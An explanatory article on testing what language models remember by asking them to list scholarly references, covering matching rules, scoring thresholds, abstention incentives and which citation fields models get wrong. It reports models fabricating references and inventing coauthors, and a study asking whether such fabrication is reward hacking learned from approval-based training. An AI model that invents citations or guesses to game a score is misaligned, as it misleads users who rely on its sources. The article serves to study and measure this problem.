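# Testing what language models know by asking them to list references from memory

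## What is a free-recall test of references, and what could it measure?

A free-recall test of references measures how well a large language model can reproduce the details of scholarly publications from memory. The tester asks the model for a list of papers on a topic, then looks up each entry to check whether the paper exists and whether the authors, year, title and other details are right. These tests became more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and scholars noticed that it invented citations. Some researchers now use them more broadly, to gauge how much factual knowledge a model holds. Whether the tests can do that depends on what exactly a list of references is taken to measure.

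A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The likelihoods depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. That text includes scholarly papers and their bibliographies, so the weights carry traces of individual publications but not a catalogue of them. According to *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for citations combines author names, title words and venues that tend to occur together, without looking anything up. The result may be a real paper with every detail right, a real paper with the wrong year, or a fabricated reference, which matches no publication.

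### The prompt

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) used a typical free-recall prompt. It asked for "10 different relevant scholarly references" about a topic and allowed journal papers, conference papers, technical reports and dissertations. The model had to use APA citation style (authors, year, title, journal or publisher), repeat nothing, and write only the list. The researchers gave this prompt to 38 models for each of 24 topics, so a model that complied would list 240 references. A casual user might type something shorter, such as "give ten papers on coral bleaching, with authors, year, title and venue" (the venue is the journal or conference that published the paper).

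Other researchers vary the test. Byun, Vasicek and Seppi (2024), in *This Reference Does Not Exist*, gave the model the title and abstract of a recent computer science paper and asked for ten works that the paper could cite. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. They accepted only papers from 2020 or later and told the models not to fabricate references.

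The score on such a test depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references. The automatic check failed to confirm 74.1% of the references in the recent condition and 55.0% in the seminal one, and all ten models did worse on recent work. When Naser asked the same topical questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, so the test measures how models respond when asked for references.

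Testers switch web search off, or reach the model through a connection that has no search, because otherwise they would be testing a search engine as well. The results therefore do not describe products that search. Seifi and Seyfi tested three models and found that 85 of 300 references matched no publication. They contrast this with an earlier study that reported no hallucinations from an OpenAI research tool that reads the web as it works, and they attribute the difference largely to the task. Systems with search still fabricate some citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses they cite are fabricated. An error rate measured without search can't be used as the rate with search, or vice versa, because a system with search can cite a paper that left no trace in its weights, and can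 also garble a paper that the model alone would have cited correctly.

### Free recall, cued recall and recognition

The test is named after a standard memory task in psychology. In free recall, people study a list of words and then write down as many as they can, in any order. In cued recall, the experimenter gives a hint for each word. In recognition, the experimenter shows the word itself, usually beside words that were not on the list, and the person only has to pick it out.

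All three tasks have counterparts for references. In free recall, the model chooses which items to produce, as when a user asks for ten papers on a topic. In cued recall, the tester chooses the paper and gives a cue, such as its title, and the model supplies the authors, year and venue. In a recognition test, the model would see a title with four possible author lists and pick the right one. Free and cued recall overlap slightly because a topic is also a kind of hint, but a topic such as "coral bleaching" still lets the model choose which papers to name.

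The difference matters because something can be stored in memory and still not be recalled. The classic demonstration is Tulving and Pearlstone's *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966). They played lists of words to 929 high-school students, announcing a category before each word or group of words ("weapons", then "bomb" and "cannon"). For the test, half of the students got a sheet of blank lines and half got a sheet listing the category names. On the hardest list, 48 words from 48 categories, students with the category names recalled about 35 words and students without them about 16. Both groups had heard the same recording in the same classrooms, so students with blank sheets still had most of the missing words in memory but could not retrieve them.

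Tulving and Pearlstone called what memory holds "available" and what a person can retrieve at a given moment "accessible", and they concluded that one cannot infer the first from the second. They also addressed the objection that a category name makes a word easier to guess. By published norms, a list word had on average only a 6.5% chance of being given as a free association to its category, far too little to explain the gap. (The same objection applies to testing models with cues. A title shows the field and often the decade, from which a model may guess the journal.) Koriat (2000), in a review of the psychology of memory, writes that people have stored far more information than they can retrieve.

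Language models can also store facts that they fail to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the crucial name or date, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage and required the model to answer each one correctly most of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately. When models of this type could write out their reasoning first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

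Calderon and colleagues also found a difference between recognition and recall. A model may correctly name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band when given the club. When the questions were multiple choice, those in the reverse direction were no harder than the others. The percentages are for encyclopedia facts and should not be applied to references. The questions were also easier than free recall in one respect, because each pointed to a particular fact, whereas a model listing papers on a topic has to come up with a paper before it can get the details right.

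### A law for people, and why it has no counterpart here

For human free recall there is even a formula for how much stays behind. Naim, Katkov and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Law of Memory Recall*, derived it from a simple picture of how people search their memory. Each recalled item leads to the item most similar to it, leaving out the one that came just before. Sooner or later the chain runs into items it has already visited and goes round in a circle, and from then on nothing new comes up. If a person retains M items, the average number recalled, R, is

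R = √(3πM/2), or about 2.17 × √M.

The derivation starts from an easier case, in which every item points to another at random. The chain then visits √(πM/2) items on average before it returns to an old one. But similarity is mutual, so if "cow" resembles "rat", then "rat" resembles "cow". Naim and colleagues showed that this halves the chance of returning to an old item at each step, and that the chain still escapes to new items after a third of such returns. The chance of getting stuck is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of what it was in the random case, which has the same effect as replacing M with 3M.

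To check the law, they estimated M, the average number of words retained, with a recognition test. After studying a list of L words, a participant saw one word from it beside a new word and had to say which was from the list. People who have forgotten the word still guess right half the time, so if a share c of the answers is correct, M = L × (2c − 1). For example, if people see 200 words and 75% of them pick the right one, they retain 100 words on average, and the law predicts that they will recall about 22. With 400 words retained, the prediction is 43, so the predicted share of retained words that people recall drops from 22% to 11%. In experiments with lists of 8 to 512 words, average recall was close to the prediction, and for lists of short factual sentences it was only slightly lower than predicted.

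For people, then, one can estimate from 22 recalled words that they retained roughly 100. One can't make the same estimate from a model's list of ten references. The law describes people recalling random items they have just studied until they can recall no more. A model asked for ten papers stops at ten because of the prompt, however many more it could have listed.

### Three quantities that one list seems to measure

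Before asking what a model knows about a topic, the tester has to say which papers count. The target set is the defined body of papers about which the tester wants to know what the model knows, for instance every paper in an index that mentions the topic in its title or abstract. Readers then tend to take a single list as evidence of three different things:

- **List accuracy** is the share of references in the model's list that are correct under a stated rule.
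- **Coverage** is the share of the target set that appears, correctly cited, in the model's output.
- **Average knowledge** is the share of the target set that the model would cite correctly if someone asked it about each paper.

Take an invented example. A topic has 1,000 papers, and a model lists ten of them without a single mistake.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List accuracy | 10 correct out of 10 listed | 100% |
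| Coverage | 10 correct out of 1,000 in the target set | 1% |
| Average knowledge | papers the model would cite correctly if asked about each, out of 1,000 | unknown |

If we assume that the model would also cite those ten papers correctly when asked about them one by one, its average knowledge is at least 1%. The list gives no upper limit, because a model that learned only these ten papers on the topic could produce the same list as one that could cite 900 of the thousand on request. Even a model that produces a poor list may do well when the tester supplies the titles.

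Coverage is less informative than it looks, because a list of fixed length limits how high it can be. Smith and colleagues' topics range from climate change, with about 1,200,000 works in the index OpenAlex, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Ten perfect references would cover less than a thousandth of one percent of the first topic and 31% of the second. That difference comes from the size of the topics and isn't evidence that the model knows more about rural school dropout.

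Coverage becomes useful when the target set is small and the tester asks for exactly that set. *Benchmarking large language models for extracting biobank-derived insights into health and disease* includes such a test, on research that uses UK Biobank, a health database covering half a million British volunteers. When the target was the ten most cited papers, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, named two, a coverage of 0.20, while GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 named none. In the same benchmark, two Claude models reached 0.80 on a different target, the 20 authors with the most UK Biobank papers. These measurements are sound but narrow, because a model that misses the ten most cited papers may have many others in its weights.

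Most free-recall tests report some version of list accuracy, which is a reasonable measure of how far to trust a list but can mislead when used to measure what the model knows. Smith and colleagues point out that their score reflects the model's most confident outputs, not the fraction of a topic that it can recall.

### Why references

Despite these difficulties, references are unusually good material for a memory test, because each has only a few parts, each part has a right answer, and public indexes record the answers. A model's account of why a war broke out is harder to grade, since it may be partly right in ways that historians dispute. Crossref registers the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers give to papers, PubMed covers medicine, and OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar cover most fields. Naser could therefore check 69,557 references from ten models by program,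 which would have been impractical by hand. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) calls invented references the "model organism" of hallucination research because they are frequent and easy to spot. The paper's own method needs no index, because it looks for inconsistencies in a model's answers about a reference.

Smith and colleagues warn that references may be more common in training text than other kinds of fact, and that nobody has tested whether their findings carry over to common sense, quantities or practical know-how. Xu and colleagues, who tested models and also searched published papers for invalid citations, found that no single database covers everything. A failed search can therefore mean either that the paper does not exist or that the database lacks it.

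## How is a recalled reference checked and scored?

A failed search doesn't prove that a paper doesn't exist, so a tester needs to search thoroughly and have a rule for how close a match has to be. Suppose Marsh, Okafor and Lindqvist published "Warm nights and symbiont loss in reef corals" in 2014. A model gives the right title, year and journal, but it names Delgado instead of Lindqvist and adds another paper's DOI. Several published rules would accept this reference, while a strict one would reject it.

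### From a line of text to a match

Early testers checked every reference by hand. Later testers wrote programs, which work in similar steps. The program first splits the reference into fields: title, authors, year, venue and DOI. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) used text patterns for this and marked a reference as unresolved if the patterns could not split it.

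Zhao and colleagues then looked up the DOI in Crossref, if the model had supplied one, and searched for the title in both Crossref and Semantic Scholar, taking up to five candidates from each. A DOI lookup alone would fail on the coral reference, because its DOI leads to the wrong paper, but a title search should find the right one. The index also has to cover the type of work being checked. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested models on US court cases as well as scholarly papers, and checked the cases in CourtListener, a database of court opinions, because scholarly indexes do not cover case law.

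Before comparing references, the program normalises the text by removing differences that don't matter. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) put titles in lower case, stripped accents from names, and collected 141 variant names for 40 venues so that an abbreviated journal title would still match. A paper can also have more than one correct reference. Of the 250 quantum computing papers they first sampled, 112 had both a preprint and a journal version, which may differ in year, venue and DOI. Rao and Callison-Burch accepted a field if it matched either version.

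The program then measures how similar the titles are. Naser divided the number of words that the two titles share by the number of different words in both together (the Jaccard index). The coral title is exact, so its similarity is 1. If the model had written "coral reefs" instead of "reef corals", the titles would share six words out of ten, for a similarity of 0.6. Naser combined title, authors and year into a score from 0 to 100:

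score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

If two correct authors out of three count as an overlap of 2/3, the coral reference scores 60 + 13 + 20 = 93. Naser called a reference confirmed at 80 or above and probable from 65 to 79, but the main results count everything below 80 as hallucinated. Zhao and colleagues weighted the title and authors as Naser did, and gave 0.15 to the year and 0.05 to the venue. On their scale from 0 to 1, a reference is "existing" from 0.85, "fabricated" below 0.60 and "unresolved" in between. The coral reference scores 0.93, so it also passes here as "existing". Neither formula includes the DOI, so the coral reference's wrong DOI doesn't lower its score.

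Weights like these can have odd results. The coral reference would score 80 on Naser's formula and count as confirmed if it had the exact title and year but three wrong authors, but it would score 76 and count as hallucinated if every author were right and the title had "coral reefs" in it.

Once the program has found the matching record, it can compare the remaining fields. Rao and Callison-Burch label each field as correct, missing, partially correct, substituted (taken from another source), fabricated or not applicable. The coral reference has a substituted DOI. Its author field is correct if only the first author's surname has to match, which was their default, and wrong if every surname does. In their test of three models with web search, requiring all the surnames lowered author accuracy from 90.7% to 79.6%. Of the references that failed only the stricter check, 27% differed in harmless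 ways, such as the coding of an accent or the handling of a multi-word surname, so some of the drop came from the check itself.

### The early scoring rules

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short literature reviews and checked all 636 references by hand. They counted a work as real if they found a publication whose title and authors both matched or nearly matched. Before calling an article fabricated, they browsed the journal issue where it should have appeared. By this rule, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. They separately counted mistakes, such as wrong years and page numbers, in references to real works.

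Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) used a simpler rule in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*. They took 11 published reviews of trials on shoulder injuries, gave the models the same inclusion criteria, and counted a reference as hallucinated if two of the title, first author and year were wrong. By this rule, 39.6% of GPT-3.5's references were hallucinated, compared with 28.6% of GPT-4's and 91% of those from Google's Bard. The rule is quick to apply but ignores the journal, the DOI and every author after the first. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*, which compares chatbots' answers about the skin disease.

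A yes-or-no verdict scores a reference with one wrong digit the same as either a flawless reference or an invented one. Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, used penalty points instead, after consulting librarians and physicians. An error in the title, journal, authors or DOI adds two points. An error in the date or web link adds one, as does irrelevance to the prompt, so the worst possible total is 11. The total doesn't show what went wrong, however. A wrong author and a wrong DOI together add four points, as do a wrong title and a wrong journal, and a misspelt author adds as many points as an invented one.

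Applied to the coral reference, the rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder: title and authors match or nearly match | Probably real, with an error in the authors |
| Chelli and colleagues: hallucinated if two of title, first author and year are wrong | Not hallucinated, since all three are right |
| Aljamaan and colleagues: penalty from 0 to 11 | 4, or 5 without a working web link |
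| Naser: match score of at least 80 | Confirmed, with 93 |
| Zhao and colleagues: match score of at least 0.85 | Existing, with 0.93 |
| Every field has to be right | Wrong |

The last rule yields all-fields accuracy, the share of references in which every checked part is correct. This can be much lower than the existence rate, the share that match a real publication. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%) from the default version of ChatGPT-5 were fabricated, but fewer than half of the references were correct in all seven parts that the researchers checked. Three labels can capture both measures. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a reference is verifiable if everything is right, inaccurate if the publication exists but some detail is wrong, and hallucinated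 if no publication matches. The coral reference would be inaccurate, which seems the most natural description.

Someone still has to decide when a garbled reference no longer identifies a real paper. Naboulsi counts a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but counts a real title with another real work's authors as fabricated, because the combination identifies a work that does not exist. Under Naser's formula, such a combination can still score 80 and pass.

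### How much the threshold matters

Naser tested ten models from six developers, but not the largest models. The prompts covered about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. The models answered each request for recent or foundational papers three times. Other prompts gave the models a list of candidate papers to choose from, and the total of 69,557 references appears to include the answers to those prompts. That would explain why the check left only 41.7% of all references unconfirmed, a smaller share than in either condition without a list.

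Naser then recalculated every model's rate with a threshold of 65 instead of 80. Seven of the ten models show how much this changed:

| Model | Hallucinated at 80 (rank) | Hallucinated at 65 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% (1) | 9.3% (1) |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% (2) | 17.8% (5) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% (4) | 11.8% (2) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% (5) | 16.7% (4) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% (6) | 23.8% (10) |
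| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% (9) | 18.0% (6) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% (10) | 22.8% (9) |

GPT-4o-mini's rate fell by almost two thirds although its references were the same, and Kimi K2.5 dropped from sixth place to last. Naser writes that the top three and bottom two models keep their positions at either threshold, but the paper's own table contradicts this, since GPT-5-nano falls from second to fifth and Llama 4 Scout rises from ninth to sixth. The rates change this much because nearly a quarter of all references scored between 65 and 79. An exact author list and year contribute 40 points, so a reference can score in that range because the model left off a subtitle.

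Most references in the probable band do seem to be real papers. To check the pipeline, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each band. It found all 75 confirmed references, 71 of the probable ones, and 8 of those scoring below 65, which the pipeline marks as hallucinated at either threshold. If those shares hold for the whole set, about 17% of the 69,557 references match no real paper, though this is a rough calculation from Naser's figures and relies on a language model as the judge. The threshold of 65 gives 17.4%, while the threshold of 80 gives 41.7%. The headline rates therefore look far too high as estimates of how many references match no real paper. They come closer to measuring how often a model fails to reproduce a title nearly word for word.

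### Checks on the checkers

A different program can err in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues tested four models on 144 research questions, collected 17,443 references, and checked 100 of them by hand in Google Scholar and DBLP, an index of computer science. The program and the manual check agreed on 75. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.63.

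Most of the mistakes were among the references that the program labelled as unresolved. Of 32 references that it labelled as existing, 31 existed, and of 33 that it labelled as fabricated, 29 were. Of 35 unresolved references, the human check found 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, and left 15 unresolved. The unresolved label covered 36–61% of references, depending on the model and prompt. When Zhao and colleagues redistributed these references according to the hand check, the range of fabrication rates rose from 16–55% to 33–75%.

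Naboulsi found that an index search alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. That figure isn't comparable with the 75%, because the labels also covered whether a real work supported the claim the model cited it for, which an index search can't check. To catch real works missing from the indexes, Naboulsi had a language model with web search re-examine every reference the index search had failed to confirm.

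Such judges make mistakes too. Rao and Callison-Burch used fixed rules to decide 93.6% of fields and a language model only for the rest. On a sample of 521 of these harder fields, the model agreed with a human annotator 80.4% of the time. Whatever the method, a hand-checked sample needs references from every label, or it can miss the label with most of the errors.

### Which references go into the percentage?

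The same data can give quite different rates depending on the denominator. Walters and Wilder found substantive errors in 24% of GPT-4's references to real works, so 76% of those references were free of such errors. If the denominator also includes fabricated references, the error-free share falls to about 62%. For GPT-3.5, it falls from 57% to 26%.

Counting only real papers also makes some fields look more accurate than they are. Chelli and colleagues report that the title was right in 99% of the references that were not hallucinated. But their rule had already excluded every reference with a wrong title and a wrong first author or year, so the only wrong titles left were in references with the right first author and year.

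Missing answers raise a similar problem. Aljamaan and colleagues recorded an "N" instead of a score for Bard, which gave no references. Microsoft's Bing delivered 70 of the 100 references they asked for, and 46 of those 70 had a faulty title. That is 46% of the references requested but 66% of those delivered. The higher figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a reference from Bing, because the lower one makes Bing look better for leaving out 30 references.

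List accuracy is calculated over the number of references delivered, so a model can raise it by listing fewer. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini listed 3,555 references and DeepSeek V3.1 listed 8,471 in response to the same prompts. The check failed to confirm 11% of GPT-5-mini's references and 29% of DeepSeek V3.1's. But DeepSeek V3.1 supplied 6,023 confirmed references, compared with GPT-5-mini's 3,149, and a reader who intends to check everything anyway might well prefer the longer list. If testers publish how many references they requested, received and confirmed, readers can work out whichever rate they need.

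Naboulsi calculated fabrication rates per answer rather than per reference, and counted an answer without any references as free of fabrication. This keeps abstentions in the data, but it also lowers the fabrication rates of models that don't give references when asked. Base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, gave references in only 5–21% of their answers, and Naboulsi warns that their low fabrication rates partly reflect this.

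### Should a blank cost anything?

An abstention is a refusal to give a reference, or a field left blank. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading language models discourages abstention. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for an abstention. Tuning a model to do well on such tests also tunes it to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*.

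Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the prompt and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 50% a mistake costs one point, and with a target of 90% it costs nine. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer from a collection of documents, deducts four points, so that answering pays only above 80% confidence. The researchers did not tell the systems about the penalty, because they wanted to measure how the products behave as sold.

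The choice of scoring can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a tester asks two models for ten papers each. Model A lists ten, seven of them correct, and model B lists only four, all correct. Model A scores higher on the number of correct references, but model B scores higher on the share of its listed references that are correct.

| Scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct references out of ten requested | 70% | 40% |
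| List accuracy | 70% | 100% |
| One point per correct reference, minus one per mistake | 4 | 4 |
| One point per correct reference, minus four per mistake | −5 | 4 |

Dividing the number of correct references by the ten requested encourages guessing, the flaw Kalai and colleagues describe, because adding a guess can never lower the score. List accuracy instead rewards stopping early, since a model that gives one safe reference and then stops gets 100%. Penalizing wrong references avoids both problems, but the tester has to decide how much to subtract for each one.

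The prompt can discourage abstention as well. Naser instructed the models, "Only cite papers you are confident exist. List at least 8 papers", but a model confident of only five papers cannot follow both instructions. Chelli and colleagues tried each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept whichever version returned more. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026), stricter demands for citations were associated with more invalid references. When Naboulsi asked for references and added that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any reference fell from 67% to 32%, though outright abstentions stayed rare.

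Naboulsi also tested whether training for approval makes models fabricate references. Asking for at least two references raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misapplied reference from 34% to 74% in models with further training. In base models, the share fell from 9% to under 1%. This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but Naboulsi points out that models could produce the same pattern by simply following the prompt. A more specific prediction, that further training would raise fabrication most for obscure papers, failed. An experiment that changed the reward during training would provide better evidence, but Naboulsi did not run one.

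The most direct reply to Kalai and colleagues is *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which argues that better scoring can't cure hallucination because a model can't detect when it lacks grounds for an answer. On this view, an abstention is just another learned pattern of words. OpenAI's summary of the Kalai paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, says instead that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The claim in *Incentives or Ontology?* seems too strong. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity, or inconsistency among its answers, helped to predict its errors, so a model does carry some usable information about what it knows. But training may not easily turn this information into well-judged abstentions. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt to train a model on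 confidence targets stated in the prompt didn't make it behave differently for different targets. The paper proposes a training method meant to fix this.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that changing how a benchmark is scored affects training only if developers train on that benchmark. Otherwise, it can only influence which models look best. Penalizing wrong references in an outside test would therefore rank cautious and reckless models more fairly, but it would not make any of them more cautious unless developers used the test in training or chose their models by its results.

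## Which parts of a reference do models get right?

When a language model names a real paper, it usually gets the journal and year right but often gets the authors wrong. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply its title, authors, journal, year, and either a DOI or a PubMed ID. The models had no web search.

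In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was a fabrication that the researchers had found in print. The other 19 had real references and served as controls. Topaz and colleagues tested whether the same text would prompt the same invented paper again, but it rarely did. The models' titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A passage is a much narrower cue than a topic such as coral bleaching. But the model still chose which paper to name, because any real paper counted, whether or not it supported the passage. The test therefore falls somewhere between free and cued recall. After searching four indexes for each title and reviewing every candidate match by hand, Topaz and colleagues sorted 24,518 responses as follows:

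| Label | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title is real and at least one identifier leads to that paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title is real but no identifier leads to that paper | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | No indexed paper has the title | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

These averages cover a mixed group of models. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated 98.4% of the time and never gave a verifiable reference. The fabrication rate was 35.3% among the five models first released in 2026.

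### Authors cause most of the errors

Topaz and colleagues compared the journal, year and authors of the 7,581 verifiable references with the real papers. The listed authors had to match the real list in order from the first author, by surname and first initial, but the model could stop before the end of the list. If a model gave the right title and DOI for the coral paper by Marsh, Okafor and Lindqvist, "Marsh, Okafor" and "Marsh et al." would both pass, but "Marsh, Okafor, Delgado" would fail.

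| Part | Correct among verifiable references |
|---|---|
| Journal | 97.1% |
| Year | 95.8% |
| Author list | 51.7% |
| All fields | 48.3% |

The table has no row for titles because a reference counts as verifiable only if its title is real. The author figure leaves out 103 references that named no individual author, but the last row counts them as wrong.

Of all responses, 30.9% were verifiable, and 48.3% of those were correct in every field, so 14.9% of all responses were fully correct. Nearly all of the errors in verifiable references were in the author lists. If every author list had been right, at least about 93% of these references would have been fully correct. The model typically gave the right first author and invented the coauthors.

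Three of the best models show how little the existence of a paper says about the rest of the reference:

| Model | Verifiable | Fabricated | Authors correct (of verifiable) | All fields correct (of all responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 18.5% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 14.5% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 13.0% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave nearly three times as many fully correct references as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who checked only whether the papers exist would rate Sonnet 4.5 at least as highly, because it gave almost as many verifiable references and fabricated fewer. With only 69 passages the figures are uncertain, but the 95% confidence intervals for author accuracy are far apart (68–88% for Opus 4.6 and 19–39% for Sonnet 4.5).

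Some of this gap may come from the scoring rule. A model that writes one name and "et al." only has to get that name right, while a model that lists nine names has to get all nine right. Topaz and colleagues don't report how many names each model listed, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap reflects knowledge rather than how many names a model tends to list.

Author accuracy among verifiable references can also make a weak model look better than it is. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 61.9%, more than twice Sonnet 4.5's score, but only 5.4% of its responses, about 44 references, were verifiable. These references may well be for the papers it had learned best.

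### Refusals and newer models

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models, at 10.2% of responses. But it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, saying it could not supply reliable details. In the 47.9% of responses where it answered, its fabrication rate was 21.3% (10.2/47.9). Calculated the same way, the rate was 13.3% for Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 18.6% for Opus 4.6.

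If a model declines mostly when it would otherwise be wrong, its remaining answers should be unusually good. Opus 4.8's answers were slightly worse than those of Opus 4.6, which answered almost every time, so Opus 4.8 doesn't seem to have declined mostly in those cases. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in knowledge, and Opus 4.8 gave only 382 responses.

Newer models appear to fabricate fewer citations. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, revisited 50 well-known findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They gave Walters and Wilder's prompts for short literature reviews to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely fabricated citations, though some models still did. They class the 2023 finding as expired, meaning that the effect has shrunk to a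 fifth of its original size or less on a trend line fitted across models. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, describes the best current models as at or approaching zero fabricated citations.

It's unclear from these results whether newer models get author lists right, since Sonnet 4.5 fabricated few references but listed many wrong authors. The two tasks also differ, because a literature review on a general subject lets the model cite works it knows well, while filling a gap in a specialized passage leaves it less choice. Some of the apparent progress since GPT-5.5 may therefore come from an easier test.

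### Small models and computer science papers

Author names were also the part models got wrong most often in a test that used ordinary free recall. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They asked for lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on 50 computer science topics in eight citation styles, which produced about 12,000 references per model. Citation style made almost no difference to accuracy.

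A program first looked for each reference in OpenAlex. GPT-5.4-mini, with web search, then rechecked every reference the program had not fully confirmed. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them.

The table shows the percentage of all listed references in which each part was correct, for lists of ten. The averages are simple means of the nine models' published rates.

| Model | Authors | Venue | Year | Title | DOI | All five |
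|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 10.4 | 26.5 | 34.4 | 35.6 | 25.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.6 | 39.3 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 10.2 | 27.5 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 25.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.9 | 13.8 | 21.5 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 0.6 |

Every model got authors right least often, at every list length. Leaving DOIs aside, venues were usually the next least accurate, and titles and years were the most accurate, with similar scores. Chen and colleagues write that this order holds for every model and list length, but in their table DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B got more venues than titles right in lists of 10 and 15.

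These rates are far below the 97% and 96% that Topaz and colleagues found for journals and years, mainly because the denominators differ. Chen and colleagues divide by all references, including fabricated ones. The biomedical results can be put on a similar footing. Among partial matches, the journal was right in 67.7% and the year in 65.0%, and a fabricated reference has no right journal or year. Over all responses, the journal was therefore right in

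0.309 × 97.1% + 0.120 × 67.7% = 38%,

and the year in 37%. The averages for Chen and colleagues' models, 26% and 34%, no longer look so different.

Model size probably explains part of the remaining gap. In three of the four model families that Smith and colleagues examined, a model with ten times as many parameters scored 0.22–0.24 higher on their 0-to-1 scale of reference quality. Whenever the biomedical test included models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references.

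The free lists could have lowered the rates, because a model has to keep going after its surest answers, or raised them, because a broad topic lets it start with papers it knows. Qwen3-32B gave a real title in only 10.5% of its responses to the biomedical passages. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model of the same generation and similar total size, got 43.1% of titles right in lists of ten. The subjects also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, but it gives no reason to think that listing papers is the harder task.

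### Why would a DOI be right when the title is wrong?

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got more DOIs right than titles, although Rao and Callison-Burch, summarizing earlier tests, describe the DOI as the least accurate field. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model has memorized unusually many exact identifiers, but they don't test this idea.

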